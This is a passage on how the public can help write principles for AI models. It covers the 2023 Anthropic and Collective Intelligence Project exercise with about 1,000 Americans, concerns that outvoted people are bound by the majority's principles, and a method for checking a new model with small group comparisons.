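People can also vote on written principles, which a model then uses to label comparisons. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, as *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles, but AI companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such methods.

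This approach needs few human comparisons, and people can read and dispute the result. But it is still a form of majority rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles most participants chose would govern the model's replies to everyone, including people who voted against them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries developing their own models repeatedly draft, test and revise their principles with public participation, which would at least give people who were outvoted another chance to object.

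Votes on principles may also differ from people's choices between answers. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, they rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies. A developer who trains a model on publicly chosen principles could therefore check it with a small set of comparisons, asking people from each group to choose between the new model's answers and the previous model's. With a hundred people per group, each judging one pair, the developer could estimate how often each group prefers the new model to within about 10 percentage points.
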